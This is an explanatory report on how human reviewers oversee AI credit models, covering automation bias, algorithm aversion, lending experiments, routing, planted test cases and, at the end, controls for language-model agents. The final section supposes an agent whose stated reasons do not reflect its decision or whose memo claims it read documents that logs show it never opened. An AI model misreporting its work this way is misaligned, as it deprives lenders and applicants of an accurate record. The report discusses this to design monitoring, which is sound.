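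Wang and colleagues came closest, by showing the algorithm's rationale to some evaluators and not others. Their results suggest that even a partial explanation can help people decide when to override, which makes it harder to argue that a reviewer can replace an explanation. But they measured whether the final decisions improved, not whether evaluators had found a fault in the algorithm. If an opaque model's rationale contradicts its recommendation, the model may be wrong, or only the explanation may be. An evaluator who overrides in both cases will correct some errors without learning which was at fault.

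## Automation bias and algorithm aversion in override decisions

A reviewer can err by following a model when it is wrong or by overriding it when it is right. A lender needs to know which mistake its reviewers tend to make, because a change that reduces one can easily increase the other.

### Following a model that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when the available evidence shows it is wrong. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice. For example, a model recommends refusing an applicant because of a missed payment, and the reviewer refuses the loan even though the file contains a letter in which the applicant's bank admits the missed payment was its own mistake. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a model gives an applicant a 4%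 risk, and the reviewer approves the loan without noticing that the payslips are forged.

Much of the early research was on aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found both errors among people using automated systems without AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, credits Mosier and Skitka with introducing the concept. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the problem to limited attention. According to the summary of their review in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about.

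Relying on a model is often justified. If the model is right 97% of the time, a reviewer who spends two minutes on a routine case and half an hour on an unusual one is probably using their time well. A reviewer can also accept a wrong score without being biased if nothing in the file contradicts it.

### Rejecting a model that is right

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described how people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. This is a particular problem in lending, because even a perfectly calibrated model appears to make mistakes. If it estimates a 5% risk of default for each of 20 applicants, one of them should default on average. A reviewer who approved that loan may then trust the model less, even though its estimate was accurate.

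A reviewer who overrides a model because of evidence it lacks is not showing algorithm aversion, even if the override turns out badly.

People may also follow advice mainly when it matches what they already believe, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. For example, a reviewer who thinks self-employed people are bad risks might accept every refusal of a self-employed applicant without checking it, but search each approval for a reason to reverse it. That reviewer could still agree with the model about as often as other reviewers do.

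### Why a 98% agreement rate proves nothing

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 970 are right and 30 are wrong. Two reviewers, Anna and Ben, each go through all 1,000 and accept 980.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right (970)** | Justified reliance: Anna 970, Ben 950 | Wrongful reversal: Anna 0, Ben 20 |
| **Model is wrong (30)** | Missed error: Anna 10, Ben 30 | Correct override: Anna 20, Ben 0 |

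Two reviewers each agree with the model 98% of the time. Anna's overrides cut the number of errors from 30 to 10, while Ben's raised it to 50. Ben may have both automation bias and algorithm aversion, since he accepted all the model's bad recommendations and rejected some of its good ones.

Researchers can detect automation bias only in cases where the advice was wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task with advice from an AI system. It counted automation bias only when the advice was wrong and the task was easy enough that people should have noticed. The estimated rate was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. An overall agreement rate would have mixed these cases with many others in which agreeing was correct.

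Even the bottom row needs a comparison with reviewers who judge the same files without seeing the model's advice. If reviewers accept 24 of the 30 wrong recommendations, the advice may not have caused all 24 mistakes. If the comparison group reaches the same wrong answer in 15 cases, the advice accounts for only about nine of them.

A lender can't easily fill in this table from its own records, because it doesn't know which recommendations were wrong. If it rechecks 100 random files, it should expect to find about three wrong recommendations. A reviewer who normally catches half of the model's errors would miss all three about one time in eight, and would then look no better than Ben.

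### Bankers and recruiters with a fair or a discriminatory AI

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for a loan or a job. About half worked in banking and half in human resources.

The researchers first needed applicants whose later performance they already knew. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that they recruited just over 500 members of the public and gave each person two tasks. One was to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, which represented doing a job. The other was a trust game, which represented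 repaying a loan. Each applicant received 100 points, which grew to 300, and could send back anywhere from 0 to 300. On average, applicants returned 108 points.

The team then trained models on these results. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and its grades strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, seeing each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the discriminatory one. Those with an AI also saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic the AI used. The researchers told them that relying on the discriminatory AI might lead them to discriminate, and that relying on the fair one would not. They paid bankers according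 to how much one of their chosen applicants had returned in the trust game, and recruiters according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had completed.

Gaudeul and colleagues expected participants to follow the fair AI more often, but participants followed both AIs equally, and neither very much. Even when the two overall grades were far apart, participants chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This was expensive for them, as the table shows.

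| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: points returned by chosen applicants | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Bankers: points if they had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Recruiters: sums completed by chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Recruiters: sums if they had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Participants without an AI did no better than chance, and having one didn't help. The advantage of following the AI may be somewhat overstated, because the models were trained on the same group of applicants and the researchers did not test them on new ones.

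The professionals also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow its recommendations than those who didn't. A lender that asks its reviewers how much they rely on a model may therefore learn very little about how often they follow it.

### How a weak influence changed the outcome

Without an AI, the professionals as a group favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women. With the discriminatory AI, according to the conference paper, they discriminated against women and became less likely to choose Italians.

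The discriminatory AI had little influence on individual choices, but it could reverse the overall result because it pushed consistently in one direction. Suppose people deciding alone make 1,000 choices between a man and a woman who are otherwise alike, and pick the woman 520 times. If an AI that always prefers the man changes 50 of those 520 choices, the woman wins only 470 times. An auditor who saw how rarely people followed the AI might wrongly conclude that it had done no harm.

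The evidence for the reversal is not entirely consistent. In the longer report's detailed analysis, both AIs reduced the bias against men, but only male participants clearly switched to bias against women. These results also combine the two professions, and bankers who decided alone had shown no preference for either sex, so it is unclear how far the reversal applies to lending.

### Was it algorithm aversion?

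EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, stresses that overseers were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behaviour in their conference paper as algorithm aversion "rather than" automation bias, although readers of the summary could easily conclude that people approve whatever an AI recommends.

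The results fit the definition of algorithm aversion, since participants mostly disregarded advice that was better than their own judgement. But they may not have disliked algorithms in general. Nobody told them during the task whether their choices or the AI's were right, so they had no way to discover that the AI was better. In later interviews with 13 participants, concerns about this lack of feedback came up. These participants also thought they could judge individual cases better than an AI, and doubted that it could assess an interview. The researchers had also asked everyone to state their preferences beforehand and then showed them a summary, which may have encouraged people to stick to those preferences.

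Gaudeul and colleagues also report signs of selective adherence, in that people followed the discriminatory AI more often when its preferences matched their own. However, this would happen even if nobody read the advice, because someone who prefers male applicants will often agree with an AI that does too. A better test is whether people's preferences affected their choices more when they had an AI, and on the whole they did not. Consistent with selective adherence, the discriminatory AI's preference for men influenced male participants more than female ones, but its preference for Germans seems to have influenced Italians more than Germans.

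The tasks also differ greatly from lending. The trust game measures whether someone chooses to return money they certainly have, while many borrowers default because they have lost a job. The professionals had no documents to check and no information that the AI lacked. They chose between two people, whereas a loan reviewer decides whether to let a recommendation on one person stand. The experiment shows that banking staff can neglect good advice, but the 55% figure is weak evidence of how often a reviewer with a real loan file would do so.

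### Online participants who copied a biased AI

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an experiment led by the University of Washington, found almost the reverse. In the study, 528 people in the US, most with little or no hiring experience, screened job applications online. In each scenario they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two belonged to another racial group and had similar qualifications, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable.

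Participants favoured neither group when they had no AI or when the AI recommended both groups equally. For high-status jobs, an AI that recommended White candidates about 74% of the time led participants to prefer them 75% of the time. Participants favoured White candidates 90% of the time when the AI recommended only them, and favoured the other group about as strongly when it recommended only that group. Participants sometimes changed their choices a great deal even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

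Wilson and colleagues' participants had less reason to resist the AI than the professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants received a flat $8.65 regardless of how well they chose, had less than a minute per CV, and had no warning that the AI might be biased. Some were probably not reading carefully, since participants selected the unsuitable candidate, whom the AI never recommended, in 15% of the scenarios.

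The experiment is also an imperfect test of automation bias. The candidates were about equally qualified, so nothing in any single set of CVs showed that the AI was wrong. Its bias was visible only across many scenarios, and each person saw just three with recommendations. Something similar could happen in lending with applicants close to the cut-off. A reviewer might have no good reason to reject any one recommendation, yet following them all could be unfair to a whole group.

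### Recruiters who relaxed with a better model

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a more accurate model makes people less careful. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so the right answers were known. Recruiters had no AI, a perfect one, or one that was right about 85% or about 75% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was, could practise with it, and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

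The theory behind the experiment is simple. If an AI is right with probability $a$, and checking a case costs the reviewer an effort worth a share $C$ of the value of a correct answer, the reviewer will check only if

$$1 - a > C$$

Suppose $C$ is 20% and a reviewer who checks always finds the right answer. The reviewer checks every case from the 75% model and gets them all right, but checks none from the 85% model and gets 85% right. The better model therefore leads to worse decisions, even though the reviewer acts rationally. The lender's problem is that the reviewer does the work of checking, while the lender and the applicant get most of the benefit.

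The results partly support this. Recruiters with the 75% model spent longer on each application and were less likely to accept the AI's recommendation. They were also more accurate on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. They were right more often too, but that difference was not statistically significant. Recruiters with any of the models did better than those with none, so the study does not support removing the model. Dell'Acqua suggests that people may sometimes make better decisions with a less accurate one.

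Recruiters also showed signs of algorithm aversion. Even those with the perfect AI did not always follow it, although they knew how accurate it was. Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the 75% model but worse with the perfect one, because they tended to rely on their own judgement whether or not it helped.

Dell'Acqua's theory implies that algorithm aversion improves decisions, because people who underestimate a model check more of its work. This holds only if checking reliably gives the right answer. A maths score is a fact, but a loan file often leaves doubt about whether the applicant will repay. A distrustful loan reviewer may therefore work harder and still reverse many good decisions.

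### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not help the radiologists in their study, and they attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came largely from the same image.

The second mistake could easily occur in lending. Suppose 10% of applicants default on average, but among people with this applicant's missed payments 20% do. The model therefore puts the risk at 20%. The reviewer looks at the same missed payments and also arrives at 20%. There is only one piece of evidence here, so the answer should still be 20%. A reviewer who treats the two estimates as independent will conclude that the risk is 36%, because each one multiplies the odds of default by 2.25:

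$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2.25 \times 2.25 = 0.5625, \qquad \frac{0.5625}{1.5625} = 36\%$$

Opacity makes this mistake harder to avoid, because the reviewer can't easily tell how much of the score comes from the missed payments.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's co-authors, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes dismiss valid findings. The same profession can therefore show both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

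### Recent experiments with loans

In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided who would receive real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. They saw basic details about each borrower, including income, race, gender and family size, according to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*. For each pair of borrowers, an AI rated one borrower's chance of default at less than 10% and the other's at more than 90%.

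Participants were more likely to override the AI when an explanation revealed that it had penalised a borrower for being female or non-White, even though following the AI would have been more profitable. They might have accepted that the prediction was accurate and still thought it wrong to act on it, so this isn't algorithm aversion in the usual sense. These overrides also complicate the two-by-two table, because a lender has to decide whether "right" means profitable or consistent with all its policies, including those on discrimination.

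Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the scores and more likely to avoid the explanations. The difference almost vanished when the explanations contained no demographic information, which suggests that people were specifically avoiding evidence of discrimination.

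A second experiment found another reason explanations go unused. An AI had rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years studying for a professional certificate. The explanation should now have been worth more to them, because if the gap had caused the high rating, they could discount the rating. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, and it rose only when the researchers walked them through this reasoning.

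Loan reviewers with private information could make the same mistake. A reviewer who knows why an applicant stopped working has the most to gain from learning whether the model counted the employment gap, but may feel less need to ask.

### Which bias prevails

Automation bias seems to be weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four studies that found none tested experts on tasks that suited their work, and the studies that did find it under similar conditions had much weaker evidence. But the survey also notes that the difficulty of predicting the future can increase automation bias, and estimating whether someone will repay requires such a prediction.

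In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A lender also makes agreement easier than correction if its override records require a reason code and evidence only when a reviewer disagrees with the model.

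Self-confidence has the opposite effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, which found that people who trusted automation more than themselves tended to go along with it. Overconfidence may explain why the Chinese loan officers overrode their model so badly in complicated cases. Studies have reached different conclusions about the effect of time pressure, which may depend on the task.

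These results suggest that an experienced loan officer who has spoken to the applicant is more likely to override the model too often, and that someone who processes hundreds of similar cases a day is more likely to accept its output too often. This is only a guess about finance, where the direct evidence is thin. The bankers in the JRC study made artificial loans, and Chan's participants made real ones but were not loan officers. Neither these studies nor the field experiments with lenders tested fraud investigators or insurance claims handlers. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit where credit is due* tested whether people can spot credit decisions based on wrong data or faulty logic, but its participants were consumers. Their judgments depended on how the researchers explained the decisions, and the effect of each explanation varied with the type of error.

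A trial registered by Su (2025), *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, is more relevant to lenders. It was due to run from September 2025 to the end of September 2026, and would give a random group of a bank's loan officers an AI assistant trained on the bank's past lending. The researchers planned to compare how officers respond to more and less accurate AI risk assessments, which would provide evidence on both rows of the two-by-two table.

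## Changes to the review process that improve overrides

A lender can try to improve overrides by changing what reviewers see, which cases they get, and how it checks and pays them. Researchers have tested some of these changes on people who work in lending, but the support for others comes from different fields or is little more than a recommendation. Telling reviewers to trust the model more or less is unlikely to help, because the same person may accept bad recommendations and reverse good ones.

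| Change | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| Show a flag instead of a score | Experiment with loan specialists |
| Explain the model's output | Field experiment at a microloan company |
| Ask for a judgement before showing the score | Experiment with loan specialists, which found no effect |
| Tie evaluation to loan quality | Before-and-after comparison at a Chinese lender |
| Limit workloads | Correlations at the same lender |
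| Send reviewers only uncertain cases | Fact-checking experiment with the public |
| Give feedback on outcomes | The same fact-checking experiment, which had no group without feedback |
| Require a second approval | Second opinions in medicine, and regulators' recommendations |
| Plant test cases | Practice in airport security |

### A flag instead of a score

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 149 US loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to judge 50 old applications each. The researchers knew whether each applicant had repaid on time, and paid the specialists 10 cents for every correct approval or refusal. An AI model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of repayment. The specialists made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order.

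| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| Exact score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The flag at 50 beat the exact score by 4 percentage points and having no AI by 6. Its lead over the exact score was 2.9 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between applications. Specialists decided about 7% faster with the flag than with the score. Flags at 30 and 70 were no real improvement on having no AI.

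A flag contains less information than a score, so it can help only if people use scores badly. These specialists gave too much weight to their own impressions. For example, a specialist might put an applicant's chance of repayment at 35% when the model puts it at 55%. If the specialist averages the two, the result is 45% and a refusal. If a flag shows only that the score is above 50%, the specialist might assume a typical score of 75%, arrive at 55% and approve, as the model would. But the flag can also do harm. If the specialist's estimate is 20% and the score is 95%, averaging them gives 57.5% and an approval, while using the flag's assumed 75% gives 47.5% and a refusal.

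Dreyfuss and Hoong derive the best threshold mathematically. Under fairly general conditions, it is close to the point at which someone who had only the model's score would be indifferent between approving and refusing. If a default costs the lender $L$ and a repaid loan earns it $G$, that point is a repayment probability of

$$t = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

In the experiment, the two kinds of correct decision earned the same bonus, so the threshold was a 50% chance of repayment. For a lender that loses £3,000 on a default and earns £600 on a repaid loan, the threshold is an 83% chance of repayment, or a default risk of about 17%. A lender whose cut-off already reflects its costs can use it as the threshold and introduce the flag by showing reviewers the provisional decision but not the score.

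The result is seriously limited because the model had all the information the specialists had and would have been right 82% of the time on its own. Anything that made specialists follow it more often would have improved their results. The experiment shows how to reduce wrongful reversals, but not how to help reviewers catch a model's errors, and a flag might make them miss more of those errors. Dreyfuss and Hoong plan experiments in which reviewers have information the model lacks.

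The best threshold may also differ between people. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that personal thresholds would add another 2.5 points, and a planned follow-up with 200 to 300 loan staff would test this (AEA RCT Registry, 2025).

Coarser signals did not help in another setting. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), members of the public who checked facts with an AI's help were about as accurate with a three-level "stoplight" signal as with the exact probability. Unlike the loan specialists, they could search the internet for information the AI didn't have.

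### Explanations and fuller files

Explanations give reviewers detail that a flag hides. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, varying how much information evaluators had about applicants and whether they saw explanations of the model's output. Evaluators with only a large amount of information or only explanations added nothing to the model's decisions. Those with both significantly reduced the default rate compared with the model alone, and gender gaps shrank.

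Lu and Zhang argue that the combination made evaluators rethink cases. Evaluators connected newly available facts with others they had overlooked, and some of these connections exposed the model's mistakes. This fits the finding in "The Power of Disagreement" that a rationale helped evaluators choose which cases to override. Similarly, "Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions" reports that loan officers working without explanations treat striking figures, such as a large jump in cash flow, as red flags that show where to ask more questions. An explanation could direct their attention in the same way, but only if they have a full file to read or an applicant to question. However, reading more about each applicant takes time.

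Explanations can also hide a fault. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) had 294 online participants play hiring managers. Participants picked one candidate from each of 20 pairs without help, then did 20 pairs with recommendations from a supposed AI and 20 more without help. When a pair included a man and a woman, the AI always recommended the man to some participants and the woman to others. Half the participants also saw counterfactual explanations, such as that candidate B would have won with a higher education score.

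Participants followed the advice about 70% of the time, and the explanations made no significant difference. Only eight people mentioned bias in response to an optional question about the tool, although others may have noticed it without writing it down. The explanations were false, because a higher education score would not have changed a recommendation that depended on sex. Reviewers can't detect discrimination from an explanation that gives a different reason for the recommendation.

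When participants in the experiment went back to choosing without the AI, those who had seen no explanations leaned towards the sex it had favoured, while those who had seen explanations leaned towards the other. The experiment had only 130 participants, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, a lender can't assume that reviewers who have worked with a biased model will make unbiased decisions when it is switched off.

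*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Written explanations of the AI's recommendations seemed to make evaluators reject more of the promising but unconventional proposals. One of the researchers said in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that evaluators who saw only the recommendation overrode the AI's wrong rejections about 80% of the time. Judging an invention is very different from judging a loan, but a fluent paragraph about why an applicant is risky could have the same effect. A lender would be safer showing which inputs mattered and where to find them in the file, so that the reviewer can check them.

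### Sending reviewers only uncertain cases

Routing sends reviewers only the cases where the model is least certain. For example, a lender's model might make 10,000 decisions, 300 of them wrong, and the lender might refer the 1,000 least certain, which include 150 of the errors. If reviewers catch half of those 150 errors and reverse 5% of the 850 correct decisions, they correct 75 errors and create about 43, which reduces the total to about 268. If they reviewed all 10,000 decisions and caught errors and reversed correct decisions at the same rates, the total would rise to 635 and the review would take ten times as long.

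With these reviewers, referral corrects more errors than it creates only if the model is wrong in more than about 9% of referred cases. If the next 1,000 cases contain only 50 errors, referring them too would correct 25 and create about 48, cancelling most of the benefit from the earlier referrals.

The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports routing uncertain cases to people. In its first stage, 1,501 US adults judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to follow it. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those it was most unsure about. In the second stage, the best policy left confident cases to the AI and uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's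 estimate for the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with a much better AI model from mid-2026. The best policy still sent some statements to people, but it was barely more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

The weakness of routing is that nobody reviews the errors the model makes with high confidence. In the lending example, the 9,000 decisions that are not referred contain 150 errors, as many as the referred cases do, and all 150 go uncorrected.

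Confident errors can also cost more. With the losses and profits above, approving an applicant with an 18% risk of default loses the lender £48 on average, while approving one with a predicted risk of 4% but a true risk of 40% loses £840. Lu and Zhang also suggest that machines can manage borderline cases, while people add most where an applicant's characteristics form no consistent pattern. Rather than route by uncertainty alone, a lender could therefore also refer cases in which documents contradict the inputs, along with a small random sample of confident decisions.

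### Judging before seeing the score

A reviewer who first sees "18%, refuse" may read the file looking for reasons to refuse. One possible remedy is to ask for the reviewer's own estimate first, though the only direct test with lending staff found no benefit. Dreyfuss and Hoong randomly varied whether specialists saw the application or the AI's output first, and whether they gave an estimate in between. Neither systematically changed their decisions. The AI's output came first in only a tenth of cases, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

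Recording a reviewer's first estimate is still useful because it shows whether the model's advice changed the reviewer's mind, and in which direction. But it takes extra time, and reviewers may defend an opinion they have already written down.

### Second approval and workload limits

A second approver helps most when the first reviewer makes many wrongful reversals. If reviewers see all 10,000 cases, requiring two independent people to agree on each reversal cuts errors from 635 to 249. With routing, a second reviewer with the same rates would approve about 38 of the 75 good reversals and two of the 43 bad ones, so the lender would make only three fewer errors than with one reviewer.

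Attaching evidence to the proposal could make the second approval more useful. For example, if checking a bank statement led the second reviewer to accept 90% of good reversals and 20% of bad ones, errors would fall from 268 to 241. These rates are illustrative. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite research in which second opinions improved cancer diagnosis, but a doctor giving a second opinion examines the case, while a busy manager may approve the reversal without examining it.

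The direct evidence for workload limits is weak. Chen and colleagues found that Chinese loan officers made worse changes at peak hours and around holidays. Neither effect remains statistically significant under the assumption that clients would have borrowed the same amount under the model's terms, up to its limit. Cutting the daily load from 40 files to 30 means employing a third more reviewers. A lender could first try the lower limit with a random half of its team. Routing may be a cheaper way to give reviewers time, since it leaves them far fewer files to read.

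### Planted test cases

A lender can test reviewers by adding old, disguised files to their queues, with recommendations the lender knows to be right or wrong. Airport security does this by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images, but the evidence that it would improve loan review is indirect.

Before planting test cases among a reviewer's real ones, the lender needs a reliable answer for each. Two experienced people could apply the lender's policy to the complete file, and the lender would use only the cases on which they agree. It should plant correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed every recommendation would get a perfect score. The system must also stop planted cases before they trigger a letter to a customer or a report to the authorities.

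If two of a reviewer's 40 daily files are tests, one with a wrong recommendation and one with a correct one, the reviewer will see 50 of each in 50 working days. A reviewer who catches 25 of the 50 errors probably has a true catch rate between 37% and 63%. Wrongful reversals are harder to measure this way. A reviewer who normally reverses 5% of correct recommendations has about a 1 in 13 chance of reversing none of the 50, so the lender should pool results across the whole team.

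Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. If the model is wrong 3% of the time, a reviewer sees about one real error a day, and adding one planted error a day nearly doubles that. The catch rate measured with planted errors may therefore overstate how many errors a team would catch without them.

The most informative tests for reviewers of an opaque model would contain a fault that an explanation might have revealed, such as a score that ignores the risk of large variable-rate debts. If reviewers reliably miss the fault, the lender shouldn't present human review as a substitute for an explanation.

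### Feedback and pay

Reviewers learn slowly from loan outcomes, but planted cases can show them the correct answer immediately. This feedback may not be enough, though. Participants in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues saw the correct answer after every statement and still gave the AI too little weight. Everyone received this feedback, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have done worse without it.

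The participants' main problem was overconfidence in their own information rather than distrust of the AI. When they were certain a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. This suggests that reviewers might learn more from seeing how often their overrides are wrong than from another chart of the model's accuracy.

Evaluating reviewers on loan quality has had mixed results. At the Chinese lender, it reduced the harm from personal ties but worsened the effects of fatigue and algorithm aversion. In Chan's experiment, participants whose bonuses depended on repayment avoided explanations. A target for loan defaults also strengthens reviewers' incentive to refuse good applicants.

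The pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. If properly checking a file takes effort that a reviewer values at £2 and always reveals any error, the bonus for each error caught has to be £10 when the model is wrong 20% of the time and about £67 when it is wrong 3% of the time. A bonus that large would encourage reviewers to reverse decisions on a guess unless the lender also deducted pay for wrongful reversals. The lender can apply both the bonus and the deduction to planted and rechecked cases, because it knows the right answer to those.

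### Measuring whether reviewers help

To show that its reviewers are effective, a lender needs to know how often they catch the model's errors, how often they wrongly reverse its decisions, and how their overrides turn out. It can estimate the first two by having someone else review a sample of files without seeing the model's output or the first reviewer's decision.

In the routing example, reviewers reverse 118 of the 1,000 referred decisions. The lender rereads all 118 and finds that 75 were right to reverse. It also rereads a random 200 of the 882 decisions that reviewers accepted and finds 17 errors, which implies about 75 errors among all 882.

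| | Reviewer reversed | Reviewer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Model wrong** | 75 | about 75 |
| **Model right** | 43 | about 807 |

The catch rate is therefore about 50% and the wrongful reversal rate about 5%. With only 200 accepted files in the sample, the true catch rate could be from about 39% to 61%. The lender can be more confident that review helps at all, because that depends only on whether most reversals were right, and the lender has reread every reversal.

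The 50% covers only referred cases. The model made another 150 errors that no reviewer saw, so review caught 25% of all its errors. A supervisor who is considering human review as a compensating control should ask for the share of all errors caught, which the lender can estimate by also rereading a sample of the unreferred decisions.

The results of overrides, recorded later in the override log, provide a check on the rereading. If the second reader endorsed a group of approvals but far more of those borrowers default than the model predicted, both readers may have trusted the same misleading evidence.

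The lender has to repeat these measurements whenever it retrains the model. If retraining cuts the error rate among referred cases from 15% to 8%, reviewers with the same catch rate and wrongful reversal rate would correct 40 errors and create 46.

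## Controls for language models and AI agents

A lender can eventually compare its credit scores with repayments, but it can't check a ten-page memo from a language model this way. An AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks for its user, may also request documents, change records or send letters, so the lender has to control its actions as well as its writing.

### Testing text instead of a score

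Two good memos about the same company can differ, so a lender can't test a memo against a single correct version. It can check each factual claim against the documents and list facts that any acceptable memo must include, such as an overdue tax bill. Small error rates add up in a long text. If a memo makes 40 factual claims and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about a third of memos will contain at least one error.

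An agent can also give different outputs for the same input. Suppose it recommends refusing an applicant on 90% of runs and approving on 10%. An employee who wants to approve the loan and runs the agent five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval. By contrast, the loan officers whom Berg and colleagues studied had to change an applicant's debts to get a better rating. The lender should save every run and require a reason, such as a new document, for running the agent again. Settings that reduce randomness also help, although they may only make the agent repeat the same mistake.

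Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes similar record-keeping for US brokerage firms, which FINRA oversees. FINRA's suggestions for monitoring generative AI include logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version a firm used and when.

The version matters because a supplier can change a model even when the lender changes nothing. As with a credit model, the lender can rerun, say, 300 old applications after each update. But even if the new version handles all 300 correctly, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean ten bad memos a day for a lender with 1,000 applications a day. These tests are much better at catching a general decline than a rare failure. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework for examiners mentions monitoring both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm.

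The lender also needs time to run the tests, so its contract should require notice of changes and let it keep the old version for a while. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* also advises firms to cover permitted actions, auditability and real-time monitoring rights in their contracts.

A language model can do many jobs, so a bank that tests one on summarising accounts learns little about how well it assesses a guarantee. Xiao (2026) writes in *Model risk in the age of generative AI* that banks were still racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose tools in April.

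### Stated reasons and recorded actions

A language model can write a reason for its recommendation, but that reason is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The lender can test the reason by changing the fact it cites. For example, an agent's memo might recommend refusing a loan because sales have fallen. The lender replaces the falling sales with steady ones and runs the agent 20 times on each version. If the agent recommends refusal 18 times with the original figures and 17 times with the new ones, falling sales made little difference to the recommendation.

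The stated reason may still be true, because the application may have had several weaknesses that were each enough for a refusal. But a US lender would be taking a risk if it copied the reason into an adverse action notice, which must give the actual reasons. It would be safer for a reviewer to base the decision on grounds they have checked in the documents, and to put those in the notice.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, warns that an agent's complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. A log of the agent's actions is more reliable evidence than the agent's own account, if ordinary software creates the log. For example, the log can show that the agent opened the bank statements at 10:02 and never opened the tax return, even if it claims otherwise in its memo.

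### One credit memo

Suppose a printing company asks for a £200,000 loan. An agent collects the company's accounts, bank statements and credit report, extracts the main figures, drafts a credit memo and proposes approval. According to the memo, the company has an annual cash flow of £90,000 and would repay £60,000 a year, so its cash flow covers the repayments 1.5 times. The lender requires at least 1.25 times.

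Every figure in the memo links to its source. The reviewer clicks on the £90,000 and finds it in the accounts. But according to a note three pages later, £25,000 of it was a one-off grant. Without the grant, the company covers its repayments only 1.08 times and fails the lender's policy.

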